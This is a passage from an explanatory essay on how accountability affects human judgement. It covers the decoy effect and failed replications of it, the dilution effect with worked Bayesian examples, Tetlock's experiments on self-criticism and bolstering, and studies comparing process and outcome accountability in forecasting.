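The students wrote their accounts after choosing, so this result doesn't establish that accountable people look for an argument, find the dominance argument and choose the option it favours. A student who preferred candidate A for a reason they couldn't name could have looked at the table for something to write and seen that A beat the decoy. Students who had chosen B would have had no reason to mention that fact. Nearly everyone who mentioned it would then have chosen the target, even if it had played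 no part in any decision.

The difference between the groups is open to a similar doubt. The accountable students typically wrote about 42 words and the controls about 12, and a longer account has more room for every kind of reason. Accountable students were also more likely to give a sensible reason, that the option they picked was better on the more important attribute (60% against 38%). Connolly and colleagues considered asking for reasons before or during the choice but thought that asking would change how people chose. They call their evidence imperfect but supportive, which seems fair. The random assignment shows that the regret instructions changed the choices, but the essays can't show how.

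### Giving reasons and being judged

The accountable students in these experiments expected to give reasons and expected someone to judge them. Simonson and Nowlis (2000), in *The role of explanations and need for uniqueness in consumer decision making*, found that these two expectations can have opposite effects on people's choices.

Simonson and Nowlis gave people choices between a conventional option and a less conventional one, such as whether to take the compromise option or whether to accept a gamble that might lose money. They also measured each person's need for uniqueness, which is how much someone wants to be different from others. People with a high need for uniqueness who had to explain their decisions were more likely to make unconventional choices. Simonson and Nowlis argue that having to explain makes people choose among reasons rather than options, so someone who likes to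 be different will choose an unusual reason and then the option it supports.

Concern about being judged did not explain this. Expecting to be evaluated by others pushed people back towards conventional choices. Being told what other people preferred, or that their own earlier decisions had been poor, had a similar effect.

Asking people for reasons can make them bolder or more cautious. A designer may propose something bolder than she otherwise would if her client asks for her thinking, but retreat to the usual layout if she expects a committee to mark her work. Connolly and colleagues suggest that their instructions combined both pressures, which could be why accountability did not clearly enlarge the decoy effect.

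It could also help explain Simonson's weak result for middle options in 1989, since his students faced both pressures too. Some students in a class would like to be seen choosing the middle option, and others would hate it. Maimaran and Simonson (2011) list further influences on the compromise effect, including how much else people have on their minds and their culture. An average over the whole class can easily hide these differences.

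### How general is the decoy effect?

If decoys rarely change what people choose, it hardly matters whether accountability strengthens them. For about thirty years, most marketing researchers believed the decoy effect was large and common. Dan Ariely's bestseller *Predictably Irrational* opens with a decoy that raised the share of his business students choosing one option from 32% to 84%.

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, failed to reproduce that result and several others. They suspected that the effect depends on describing products entirely in numbers, as almost all the earlier experiments had. Most people buying a television judge its picture quality by looking at the screen rather than by reading a rating such as 8.0.

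In one experiment, 791 people chose between a 73% chance of winning $12 and a 28% chance of winning $33. Some also saw a decoy, a 28% chance of winning $30. When the chances appeared as percentages, the decoy raised the share choosing the $33 gamble from 21% to 37%. When they appeared as the shaded part of a wheel, the share went from 34% to 35%. People also chose between televisions. When picture quality was given as a numerical rating, a decoy raised the share choosing the television it was meant to favor from 33% to 57%. When quality was shown with sample pictures, that share fell from 53% to 35%.

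Over the whole series, the decoy effect was significant in four of five tests that used only numbers, and in two of five where a picture or a description accompanied the numbers. It never appeared in 27 further studies where people could taste, touch or see at least one of the attributes. In some of these, the decoy seemed to put people off the option it was meant to help. People who tasted ordinary cherry and grape Kool-Aid, a soft drink, chose grape 53% of the time. When there was also a watered-down grape, only 39% chose the ordinary grape, a drop that just missed statistical significance.

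Some of these studies had fewer than a hundred participants and could easily have missed a modest effect. But Yang and Lynn (2014), in *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect*, tried 91 times to produce the attraction effect, using 23 kinds of product, and succeeded reliably 11 times. If each attempt had a 5% chance of a false positive, four or five would have succeeded by chance. Eleven is more than that, but Yang and Lynn calculate that it is significantly fewer than studies of this size should have produced. They also found that pictures and meaningful verbal descriptions made the effect much smaller.

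Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that this was unsurprising, because people usually have stronger grounds for choosing than the presence of a decoy, and a decoy can't work if they don't notice that another option dominates it. Huber, Payne and Puto also argued that a decoy will do little for people who already have a clear preference, such as someone who likes cherry and dislikes grape, because they have no tie to break.

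This is a reasonable defence of the theory, but it greatly narrows the theory's scope. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) see a clear limitation in the earlier research because it studied only people who were nearly indifferent between the options. A decoy was never likely to sway a shopper with firm tastes. The defence is also circular if the only sign that people lacked a clear preference is that the decoy worked on them. Simonson's think-aloud study partly avoids this problem because he had the importance ratings before anyone chose.

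The decoy effect occurs in real choices as well as hypothetical ones. In two experiments Simonson described in 1989, people played one of their chosen gambles for real money, and decoys still influenced them. Later preregistered studies found the effect repeatedly across different displays, but its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphics. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) still treats the effect's scope as uncertain.

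This evidence weakens the claims about shopping more than it weakens the experiments on accountability. Simonson, like Connolly and colleagues, described the options in numbers, the format in which the decoy effect is most dependable. Both also compared people who saw the same options under different instructions, and a failure to find the effect with soft drinks doesn't affect that comparison. But their results are a less reliable guide to everyday choices. A manager who has met both applicants knows more about them than two ratings each, and will often prefer one before meeting a third. The results apply more readily to committees that compare candidates by their scores on a form.

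The Kool-Aid result is especially hard for the justification account to explain. Anyone can see and say that ordinary grape is better than watered-down grape, so if a safe argument were enough, the diluted drink should have provided one as good as the $3.10 beer did. The tasters may simply have known which flavour they liked, or an argument may need numbers to sound like a reason. People may also see little need for an argument when nobody is going to ask for one, and Frederick and colleagues did not tell any of their tasters that they would have to defend their choice.

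## Irrelevant facts and the dilution effect

In 1981 the psychologists Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Richard Lemley asked people to predict a student's grades from the hours he studied. People predicted very different grades for a student who studied 3 hours a week and one who studied 31. When they also read details such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved towards the average, sometimes by a lot, although other students had judged those details useless. This tendency of irrelevant facts to make predictions less extreme is called the dilution effect.

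Tetlock and Boettger found that accountability made this effect stronger, as Simonson had found with decoys.

### Why dilution is an error

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all students get above-average grades, and that these students are four times as likely as the others to study 31 hours a week. Before we know anything about Robert, the odds that he is above average are 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability, multiplies those odds by how much likelier each new fact is if he is above average than if he isn't:

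new odds = old odds × P(fact if above average) / P(fact if not)

Learning that Robert studies 31 hours a week makes the odds 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. If cheerful students are equally common in both groups, learning that he is cheerful multiplies the odds by 1. Three such facts leave the odds at 4 × 1 × 1 × 1 = 4 to 1, so the probability is still 80%.

Now suppose someone works out what each fact would suggest by itself and takes the average. The study hours suggest 80% and each of the three irrelevant facts suggests 50%:

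(80 + 50 + 50 + 50) / 4 = 57.5%

Ten irrelevant facts would bring the estimate below 53%. The mistake is treating an uninformative fact as evidence for 50%.

Averaging is only one possible explanation of the dilution effect. Nisbett and his colleagues thought that people judge by resemblance. A student who studies 3 hours a week closely resembles the usual picture of someone with bad grades. If he also plays tennis and keeps plants, which aren't part of that picture, he resembles it less, so bad grades seem less likely. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that irrelevant details dilute a prediction when they are atypical of the kind of person described, while typical details can leave it unchanged or even strengthen it. Simple averaging can't explain this, because an irrelevant fact should pull the prediction towards the middle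 however typical it is.

### Robert and David

Tetlock and Boettger had 160 students predict the grade average of a person called Robert. The students also judged how likely a psychotherapy patient called David was to be a child abuser, on a scale from 1 to 11. Some students read that David had violent sexual fantasies and a serious drinking problem, while others read that he wanted to adopt a second child and volunteered at a local school.

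A quarter of the students got only these relevant facts. Another quarter also got irrelevant ones, such as that David had an IQ of 110, liked telling jokes and had hurt his back skiing. The third group got additional relevant facts pointing the same way. If Robert studied 31 hours a week, for example, he also enjoyed intellectual activities. The last group got additional facts pointing the opposite way, so the hard-working Robert found most of his courses boring. Half of each group expected the taped interview, and the other half answered confidentially.

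All the students had five minutes to write down their thoughts before predicting. The researchers told them that they might not find the information useful, and that if they had nothing useful to go on, they should predict the average, which was 3.0 for grades and 6 for David. The table shows how far the students' predictions were, on average, from those values.

| Information | Robert, confidential | Robert, accountable | David, confidential | David, accountable |
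|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Irrelevant facts added | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| More facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |
| Facts pointing the opposite way | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The irrelevant facts removed about 45% of the distance for Robert and 38% for David when students were not accountable, and about 82% for both when they were. Accountable students who knew that Robert studied 31 hours a week, but also that he was cheerful and played some tennis, predicted that his grades would barely differ from an average student's.

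Accountable students reacted to irrelevant facts in almost the same way as to facts that pointed the other way. For Robert, the difference between those two rows of the table was 0.14 when answers were confidential and less than 0.04 under accountability. For David, it fell from 1.3 to 0.2. If accountability had made the students better at telling useful facts from useless ones, the irrelevant facts should have affected them much less than the contrary ones.

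Each number in the table comes from only 20 students, and the extra dilution under accountability was significant for both Robert and David, but not by a wide margin. The similar results for the two men are somewhat reassuring, although the same students judged both.

### More thought, or more caution?

A student who expects an interview might predict a B defensively, so that nobody can accuse her of being wildly wrong. If so, accountability would have changed what the students were willing to say, not how they thought.

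Tetlock and Boettger designed the experiment to separate these possibilities. If accountable students were only being cautious, their predictions should have stayed near the middle of the scale whatever they had read. But when students had only the relevant facts, the accountable ones were no closer to the middle than the others. When extra facts pointed the same way, the accountable students moved further from the middle than the others did, by a full point in David's case (3.65 against 2.65). Caution would hardly make them readier than the others to call David a likely abuser.

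In nearly every comparison, the extra facts influenced the accountable students more than the others, whether or not the facts were relevant. The exception is David with contradictory evidence, where predictions were already so close to the middle that they had little room to move.

These results rule out general caution, but the students may still have been selectively cautious, going as far from the middle as they thought they could justify. A student who knows only that Robert studies 31 hours a week would struggle to explain to an interviewer why she predicted average grades. Once she has read about the tennis and the short relationships, she can cite those. Likewise, a long list of reasons to suspect David makes an extreme judgement easier to defend. Tetlock and Boettger offer a similar explanation, that accountable people try to work everything into a defensible judgement.

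### Reading meaning into tennis

In their notes, some students treated the irrelevant facts as evidence about Robert's grades. Robert had never dated anyone for more than two months, which one student took as a sign of emotional instability and therefore of poor grades. Another decided that because he was cheerful he was probably superficial, which also counted against him. A third thought that occasional sport showed a high energy level, which would help him academically. Tetlock and Boettger write that accountable students often pushed such interpretations to the point of implausibility.

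Two coders scored the notes for integrative complexity, a measure of how many interpretations a person considers and how well they connect them. A score of 1 means the person sees a single theme, for instance that Robert does nothing but study, and a 7 means they see several and explain in detail how they interact. Among students who read irrelevant facts about Robert, the average was 2.1 with accountability and 1.5 without. Among those who read only his study hours, accountability made no difference, presumably because they had little information to interpret.

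A score of 2.1 is still low. A writer at level 2 has begun to add qualifications or admit uncertainty but doesn't yet set out competing interpretations. The accountable students were therefore thinking about Robert in an only somewhat more complicated way.

When the added facts were irrelevant, people who thought in more complex ways made more moderate predictions (the correlation was −0.46 for both Robert and David). When the added facts all pointed the same way, they made slightly more extreme predictions, though that correlation was too weak to be significant by itself. One would expect this pattern if complex thinkers used more of the information, whether or not it was relevant.

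But complexity explains only part of the effect of accountability. Among students given irrelevant facts, the correlation between being accountable and making an extreme prediction was −0.36 for Robert and −0.35 for David. Adjusting statistically for complexity weakened these correlations to −0.21 and −0.23. The additional dilution under accountability remained significant for Robert after a similar adjustment, and narrowly missed significance for David. The coders' scores may be too crude to capture all the relevant thinking, or accountability may also work in some other way, such as by making people feel that it is risky to leave out a fact.

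Complexity also doesn't explain why people dilute in the first place. Students whose answers were confidential still diluted, even though the complexity of their notes was not significantly related to their predictions.

### Why would the experimenter mention it?

The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people in a conversation normally expect each other to say only what is relevant. If a friend describes Robert and mentions his short relationships, a listener will reasonably wonder how they relate to his grades. A student may likewise assume that Robert's tennis probably matters because a psychologist chose to include it. On this view, the students who showed the dilution effect were being cooperative listeners, and an upcoming interview gave them even more reason to cooperate.

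Tetlock and Boettger raised this objection themselves. They predicted that dilution would disappear if the extra facts were so remote that nobody could connect them with Robert, such as methane storms on Jupiter. But they also noted that dilution occurs in laboratory tasks with marbles and bags, which have a well-defined right answer.

The objection needs another step to show that dilution is rational. Someone who believes that tennis matters, but has no idea whether it helps or hurts, has no reason to move from 80%, because the two possibilities balance. She needs a reason to think the added facts count against the first one, perhaps that people who mention a striking fact and then keep talking are often about to qualify it.

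In 1996 Tetlock, Jennifer Lerner and Boettger tested the objection by telling some people that the information had been checked for relevance and warning others that some of it might be irrelevant. People who didn't have to justify their predictions showed the dilution effect even after the warning. Accountable people showed it strongly when told that the information had been checked, but not when warned.

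This suggests that accountable people were paying close attention to what their audience seemed to want. If the researchers seem to consider a fact important, a student who ignores it may have to explain why. After a warning, she can leave it out and easily explain her choice. The interview in the 1989 experiment was also supposed to be about the kinds of information people use, so it probably didn't encourage the students to admit that they had used only one item on the page.

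### Does the basic effect depend on conversation?

Researchers still disagree about dilution in people who are not accountable. Igou and Bless (2005), in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, gave people positive or negative information about a product and found that adding irrelevant information weakened its influence. The effect disappeared when they warned people beforehand that some of the information might not be relevant. This conflicts with the 1996 result for people who didn't have to justify themselves.

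Kemmelmeier (2007), in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, reanalysed their data and found weak support at best for their explanation. Neither his own experiment with 224 people nor a meta-analysis combining the results of the available studies supported it. In his experiment, only people with a strong need for structure diluted their judgements. He also argued that dilution occurs in auditing, where the company supplying the information may be trying to deceive the auditor, so the auditor can't assume it is being helpful. Igou (2007), in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect*, defended the original study. Kemmelmeier replied in *Is Diagnostic Evidence on the Dilution Effect Weakened When Nondiagnostic Objections Are Added?*, a title that suggests he considered the objections irrelevant.

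Another way to test the idea is to have someone other than the experimenter supply the trivia. Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017), in *The dilution effect*, gave 185 people a summary of a real court case from Paris, in which a man called Siem was accused of an assault that led to another man's death. People estimated how likely it was that Siem had committed the assault, then read that he had repeatedly threatened the victim. Half also read that he took long strides and liked bright clothes. Some people read all this as information added to the inquiry. Others read it as testimony, in which a reliable witness reported the threats and an unreliable one described the walk and the clothes.

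| Average estimate, before and after | Threats only | Threats, strides and clothes |
|---|---|---|
| No witnesses named | 61% → 70% | 64% → 69% |
| Witnesses named | 59% → 66% | 63% → 61% |

The threats raised people's estimates less when they were presented with the irrelevant details, and having witnesses didn't prevent this. Madsen and colleagues conclude that dilution doesn't depend on trusting the experimenter to provide relevant information.

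That conclusion is a little strong. Where no witnesses were named, both groups ended at almost the same estimate, and their estimates changed by different amounts largely because they started at different points. Where witnesses were named, an unreliable witness may have made the whole case against Siem look weaker, which would be a sensible reason to doubt it. The researchers still chose which testimony to include in the summary, so a reader could assume that the clothes were mentioned for a reason.

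In a second study by Madsen and colleagues, 100 people estimated how a jury would react. The estimate rose from 57% to 72% when a reliable witness reported the threats, then fell to 64% when an unreliable witness added the irrelevant details. When the witnesses swapped roles, the details caused no dilution, but the unreliable witness's report of the threats had already lowered the estimate from 64% to 56%, so there was no increase to dilute.

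The conversational account probably doesn't fully explain dilution, since dilution still occurs in several settings where people have little reason to assume that every fact is relevant. The account has better support, from the 1996 experiment, as an explanation of the additional dilution that accountability causes.

### Which prediction is wrong?

The dilution effect shows that people's predictions with and without irrelevant facts are inconsistent, but not which prediction is mistaken. In five experiments, Sanborn, Noguchi and colleagues (2020), in *A dilution effect without dilution*, found that people combined relevant and irrelevant evidence accurately and made their mistake when they had the relevant evidence alone. Most researchers had assumed the opposite, that people judge the relevant fact correctly and go wrong when they combine it with irrelevant ones.

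In an earlier version of the work, *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect*, the researchers showed people simple visual patterns and asked how much more likely the evidence was under one possibility than under the other. This let them compare each answer with the correct one, which is impossible in Robert's case. Their explanation for the error is that when people see only one feature of something that normally has two, they guess that the other fits the first, and so end up with more evidence than they were given. People don't need to guess when they are shown a second feature, even an irrelevant one.

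If people think about Robert in this way, reading only that he studies 31 hours a week leads them to imagine a very studious person, and the detail about tennis replaces some of what they imagined with something neutral. The diluted prediction would then be the better one. Tetlock and Boettger did not check how well study hours predict grades, so the students who predicted grades close to the average may have been more accurate.

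This could explain ordinary dilution, but it doesn't easily explain why accountability increases it. Accountable students made much the same predictions as the others when they had only the relevant fact, but sharply different ones when they also had irrelevant facts. Accountability therefore seems to have changed how students used the additional facts.

The result also needs testing on people who make such judgements for a living. *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence* (Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, 2006) reports that earlier experiments had found dilution in auditors' judgements, but no effect of accountability on its size. In the paper's own sample of internal auditors, accountability affected both how often dilution occurred and how large it was, but the seniority of the person the auditor reported to made no significant difference. Auditors always expect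 their work to be reviewed, so an experimenter's instructions may add little to the pressure they already feel.

### Too many considerations

When a decoy is present, an accountable person relies too much on one convenient comparison, such as that the $2.80 beer is better than the $3.10 one. In the dilution effect, she relies too little on her one good reason because she tries to use all the others too. Tetlock and Mellers accordingly list distraction by weak evidence and aversion to risk as separate harmful effects of accountability.

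The two have something in common, because considering a fact is also easier to defend than ignoring it. Reviewers can ask why a report left out a fact, but they will rarely ask whether a fact it mentions deserved any weight. Suppose a manager has a work test that predicts performance well and a form with eight boxes for other impressions. If she has to justify her choice to a panel, she may fill in every box and let each one count, and so hire a worse candidate than she would have using the test alone. She may well have worked harder than anyone else on the decision, and she hasn't played safe in the usual sense.

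Asking her to think more carefully could therefore make things worse, while telling her she may leave boxes blank might help. Tetlock and Boettger point out that the same readiness to consider more evidence makes people less overconfident in other tasks, where the facts they would otherwise neglect are useful.

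## When having to answer to others improves thinking

People who read a series of facts tend to be influenced more by the early ones than the late ones, which psychologists call the primacy effect. In 1983 Tetlock gave people the evidence in a criminal case and asked for their judgment. Those who knew before reading that they would have to justify it remembered the evidence better and showed no primacy effect. Sluga's dissertation on accountability, *Hour of Judgment*, points out that finding out only after reading didn't help.

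Tetlock found similar improvements in two other tasks. People who read an essay usually assume that the writer believes it, even if they know the writer was assigned a side. Accountable readers made more allowance for the assignment. In a 1987 study with Kim, people who had to justify their predictions about other people's personalities were less overconfident.

Trying harder doesn't seem to explain these results. Telling people that the personality task was important made them more overconfident. The essay error also got worse when people expected to describe their impressions to someone who knew nothing about the subject. Tetlock and colleagues use these contrasts to separate justifying a view from merely caring about it or passing it on. Someone passing on an impression has a reason to keep it simple, while someone justifying it has to consider what the listener could object to.

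### What kind of audience helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that people are most likely to think critically about their own judgments when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. They also need to believe that the audience is interested in accuracy and in how they reached their conclusion, is reasonably well informed, and is entitled to ask.

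Timing matters because a person who expects questions can read the evidence with them in mind. Someone who learns about the questions after reading it has only a memory of the evidence, which first impressions have already shaped. If they have also announced a conclusion, they have a position to defend.

People who don't know their audience's views can't simply agree with them. Tetlock assumes that people avoid mental work when they can, and agreeing with the listener takes very little. Managers who rate their own staff, for example, know that the staff want high ratings, and Sluga notes that accountability to the staff often raises the ratings.

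An audience's interest in accuracy matters because people supply whatever the audience rewards. Chang and colleagues give the example of forecasters who answer to people who like funny explanations. Those forecasters would presumably write funnier explanations without forecasting any better. People also have a reason to check their reasoning when the audience asks how they reached a conclusion, since a lucky guess won't satisfy that audience. Well-informed listeners are more likely than the wine collector's friends to notice a gap in an argument.

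The last condition is legitimacy, without which accountability can cause resentment. In a passage Beck quotes in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Lerner and Tetlock write that people who think an audience has no business influencing them may assert their views more vigorously or stop trying. Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment, and that those that do must be designed carefully.

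Even a well-designed audience doesn't guarantee a better answer. The interview in Tetlock and Boettger's dilution experiment met most of these conditions, yet it made students more easily swayed by irrelevant facts.

### Shifting, anticipating and defending

In a 1989 experiment, Tetlock and colleagues tested timing and knowledge of the audience's views, the two conditions central to Tetlock's early theory. They asked 325 people about affirmative action, charging tuition at the University of California, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. One group answered confidentially. The others expected to justify their opinions to another participant, who was a liberal, a conservative or someone they knew nothing about.

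Half of each group wrote down their thoughts on the issues before marking their positions on a set of scales, and the other half wrote them down afterwards. The researchers scored the notes for integrative complexity, using the same 1 to 7 measure as Tetlock and Boettger. Positions in the table also range from 1 to 7, and higher numbers are more liberal.

| Audience | Complexity, notes first | Position, notes first | Complexity, position first | Position, position first |
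|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 4.80 | 1.64 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 4.68 | 1.39 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 5.49 | 1.32 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 4.37 | 1.47 | 4.67 |

People who wrote their notes first and knew the audience's views shifted towards those views, by about 0.7 points when the audience was liberal and 0.4 when it was conservative. Most participants were already liberal, which may have made them more reluctant to move right. Those who knew the audience's views and wrote their notes first did not show significantly more complex thinking than people with no audience.

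Those who wrote first for an unknown audience had the most complex notes. Tetlock calls this preemptive self-criticism, because people try to think of objections before anyone raises them. For instance, a participant might write that some crimes are bad enough to deserve death but that courts make mistakes. Their average position was only 0.12 points closer to the middle of the scale than that of the group with no audience, although moving towards the middle would have been an easier way to prepare for a stranger.

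The same unknown audience had the opposite effect on people who had already marked their positions. Their complexity score was 1.39, lower than the 1.64 of people who had also taken a position but didn't have to justify it. Tetlock calls this defensive bolstering, where people put their effort into finding reasons why they are right. People's thinking became simpler only when they had both taken a position and had to justify it, since without an audience complexity was about the same whether or not they had marked their positions first.

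People who marked their positions immediately hardly moved towards the views of a known audience. Tetlock and his colleagues had expected people to agree with the audience almost automatically, whether or not they had time to think. It seems that people needed the writing time to imagine how a liberal or a conservative would see the issue, and that some then found that view more convincing.

The experiment shows that the same instruction can make people more or less self-critical, depending on whether they have already committed to a position. It provides little evidence about whether anyone reached a better conclusion, because views on the death penalty can't be checked against an agreed correct answer.

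### Thinking differently or only talking differently

A person who tells a liberal that she opposes the death penalty may have changed her mind, or she may want a pleasant conversation. Tetlock and his colleagues could look into this because even the accountable participants' notes were private and anonymous, while the participants knew that their partner would see the positions they marked.

The private notes shifted in the same direction as the public positions. Among people who wrote first, those facing a liberal listed an average of 2.00 liberal and 0.49 conservative thoughts per issue. Those facing a conservative listed 1.49 and 0.93, and those with no audience listed 1.75 and 0.78. Adjusting statistically for these thoughts reduced the shift in public positions but did not eliminate it. Part of the shift therefore seems to have involved a change in what people thought about, and some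 of the rest may have been politeness.

This isn't conclusive, because participants may have used the notes to rehearse for the conversation. Someone who lists liberal arguments before meeting a liberal hasn't necessarily accepted them. Some may also have doubted that the notes were anonymous, because they expected a taped discussion afterward.

The timing of the instructions provides a better test. In the 1983 experiment, some people learned they would be accountable before reading the evidence, and others learned afterwards. Both groups faced the same audience and had the same reason to say something acceptable, so if accountability had affected only what they were willing to say, their judgments should have been similar. But only the early warning removed the primacy effect, so accountability must have changed how people took in the evidence.

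Researchers could also remove the audience and ask people for their views again. Tetlock described to Beck what he calls elastic-band shifts, in which people move towards an audience's view and return to their own when the audience goes away. Someone who had really changed her mind would give the new answer in private too. The 1989 experiment couldn't distinguish between the two because participants stated each position only once.

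Accountability can raise people's scores on a task with right answers without improving their thinking. Suppose a forecaster says 95% for events that happen 80% of the time. If she starts saying 80% because she is afraid of looking foolish, her forecasts will be more accurate, but she will understand the events no better than before. Tetlock and Mellers describe a related problem with analysts who have to decide which countries are building nuclear weapons. Under pressure, an analyst may raise the alarm on weaker evidence. She will then miss fewer weapons programs but accuse more innocent countries, and she may be no better at telling the two apart. A study therefore needs to measure both how well people distinguish the cases and how confident or cautious they are.

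### How far the benefits extend

Lerner and Tetlock conclude that accountability reduces errors caused by too little attention or self-criticism, but has no effect on errors caused by never having learned a formal rule. Someone who doesn't know that small samples vary more than large ones is unlikely to work it out just because they have to explain their answer to an interviewer. Accountability makes judgments worse when the wrong option is the easiest to justify, as it can be with decoys, or when people don't realise that a piece of information is useless.

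A manager makes the sunk cost error when she puts more money into a failing product because of what she has already spent and cannot recover. Results are mixed on whether having to answer to others reduces this error. In Fox and Staw's 1979 business simulation, people were most likely to put more into a failing policy when their jobs were insecure and they had to answer to a sceptical board. But in Simonson and Nye's 1992 study, people who had to justify their decisions to others were less likely to make the error.

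Simonson and Staw's experiment of the same year suggests that the effect of accountability depends on what people have to answer for. Participants accountable for how they made their decisions put less additional money into a losing course of action than those accountable for the results. This makes sense because a manager who answers for results can be vindicated only if a failing product recovers, while one who answers for her method can defend giving up on it. However, Sluga reports that Schulz-Hardt and colleagues later failed to replicate this finding.

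*Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* (Aleksovska, Schillemans and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2019) reviewed 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016. The most common effect was that accountable people took longer to decide. This suggests that they put in more effort, but people can also spend extra time talking themselves into a worse choice.

Some of the benefits extend to professionals. Accountable Governance, a research project based at Utrecht University, describes an experiment modelled on a classic study, in which regulators and students judged a case from conflicting and incomplete information. Accountable regulators took longer, recalled the information more accurately and did not give too much weight to what they had read last. Tetlock studied a different error in 1983, but in both errors the order of the evidence affects the verdict.

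Advertising staff did less well in a simulated meeting that Brown described in *Do the Right Thing* (1999). Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they answered to over what was most accurate. Agency staff usually have a good idea of what those people want to hear, so this result is as expected under Lerner and Tetlock's conditions.

Most of these experiments cover a single session, whereas people at work make one decision after another and are only sometimes checked. *Does accountability always work?* (Roddel, 2021) reports University of Notre Dame research in which people found it hard to keep suppressing their biases across decisions when accountability was intermittent.

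### Answering for the method or the result

Laboratory studies mostly favour process accountability. In 1996 Siegel-Jacobs and Yates asked people to estimate probabilities about other people's attitudes. The estimates were better calibrated when people had to answer for how they made them, meaning that things they called 70% likely came closer to being true 70% of the time. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but doesn't tell him how to do it.

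The advantage depends on the task. De Langhe and colleagues (2011) studied people learning to make predictions from several pieces of information, or cues. According to Patil and colleagues, outcome accountability reduced performance on simple tasks that rewarded analysis, but improved it when people had to consider the cues together because the meaning of one depended on the others. For example, a long gap on a CV may mean one thing for a new parent and another for someone who has been fired repeatedly. People who expect to explain their method may prefer rules they can put into words, which are less useful for this kind of task.

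Sluga describes similar results from Eskenazi's experiments with puzzles that depend on a flash of insight. People had to find a word that goes with three others, such as "cheese" for "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". Those who were accountable for their process did worse than those who weren't accountable at all. It is hard to justify how one thinks of "cheese", and trying to do so in advance may make the word harder to find.

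Nobody has established why process accountability usually works better than outcome accountability in the laboratory. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that answering for results is more stressful because people can't fully control them. But Sluga found only one study that had measured stress, and stress was about the same in both groups. Another explanation is that process accountability makes people consider more information. An eye-tracking study found that they did search more, but Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference.

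The comparisons may also be unfair. Patil and colleagues point out that people in the process groups usually expected an interview about their thinking, which suggests that the researchers valued their views. People in the outcome groups often got only a bonus for good results. Some of the apparent benefit of process accountability could therefore come from being treated with respect. Sluga adds that this literature has almost no independent replications.

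### Ten months of forecasts

Chang and colleagues ran a much longer test, from August 2014 to June 2015. The 1,850 volunteers could forecast up to 137 political and economic events, alone or in teams, and update their forecasts as often as they liked. The researchers gave everyone a 90-minute training course, then randomly assigned them to be held accountable for their process, their accuracy or an equal mixture of the two.

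Half of each process score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and following links to news stories. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful the written explanations were and how well they applied the training. On average, about eleven people rated each explanation. Participants knew roughly how the researchers scored habits but not which habits counted, so they couldn't easily inflate that half of the score.

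The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a question with several possible answers, it is

Brier score = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to answer i, and oᵢ is 1 if that answer turned out to be right and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster who gives 75% to an event that happens, and so 25% to its not happening, scores (0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.125. Saying 50% every time on questions with two answers earns 0.5, and lower scores are better.

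| Accountable for | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Explanations that led a reader to update |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Both | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The group held accountable for accuracy did best, and its lead over the process group grew during the tournament. Among individual forecasters, the difference was much smaller, about 0.02 on the Brier score, and it disappeared when the researchers used the plain distance between forecast and outcome. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on the early questions and diverged on the later ones, so an hour-long experiment would probably have missed the difference.

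In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods more were also more accurate, so the methods themselves were not the problem. Chang and colleagues suggest that people who answer for accuracy feel freer to experiment and drop what doesn't work, while people who answer for process are more likely to stay within the guidelines.

But the groups also received different feedback. Forecasters accountable for accuracy got a score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Those accountable for process could see what had happened, but got their detailed accuracy scores only after the season, so they may have learned less. About 20% of the process group dropped out, compared with about 15% of the accuracy group, which could have affected the comparison in either direction.

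The benefit of accountability over no accountability is harder to estimate. In a separate part of the study, people with no accountability scored 0.411 and people accountable for accuracy scored 0.282. The difference is large, but the first group also had no training and got no feedback on its forecasts. The lack of training probably doesn't explain the difference, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for accuracy scored 0.269. The lack of feedback might, since people who never find out how they did have little chance to improve.

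The process group wrote the most persuasive explanations because its members had to answer for their process. Other forecasters changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading them, compared with 8.2% for explanations from the most accurate group. Readers' changes were in the right direction 85% of the time, and each change improved their accuracy by about the same amount whichever group wrote the explanation. Because readers changed their forecasts more often after reading the process group's explanations, they learned more in total from that group, even though its own forecasts were the least accurate.

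## Why a capable expert may choose what looks right

An expert who knows which answer the evidence favours may still have good reason to give another if her career depends on how competent she seems and her evaluator sees only part of what she knows. Keynes wrote in 1936 that, according to worldly wisdom, "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". Economists have since built mathematical models of when following that advice is in an expert's interest. Unlike most explanations of the decoy and dilution effects, these models don't require anyone, including the evaluator, to reason badly.

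### A credit analyst's report

In an invented example, a credit analyst has to report whether a borrower will repay (A) or default (B), and 70% of borrowers repay. Half of all analysts are competent and get a signal that always matches the truth. The other half get a signal no better than a coin flip. No analyst knows which kind she is.

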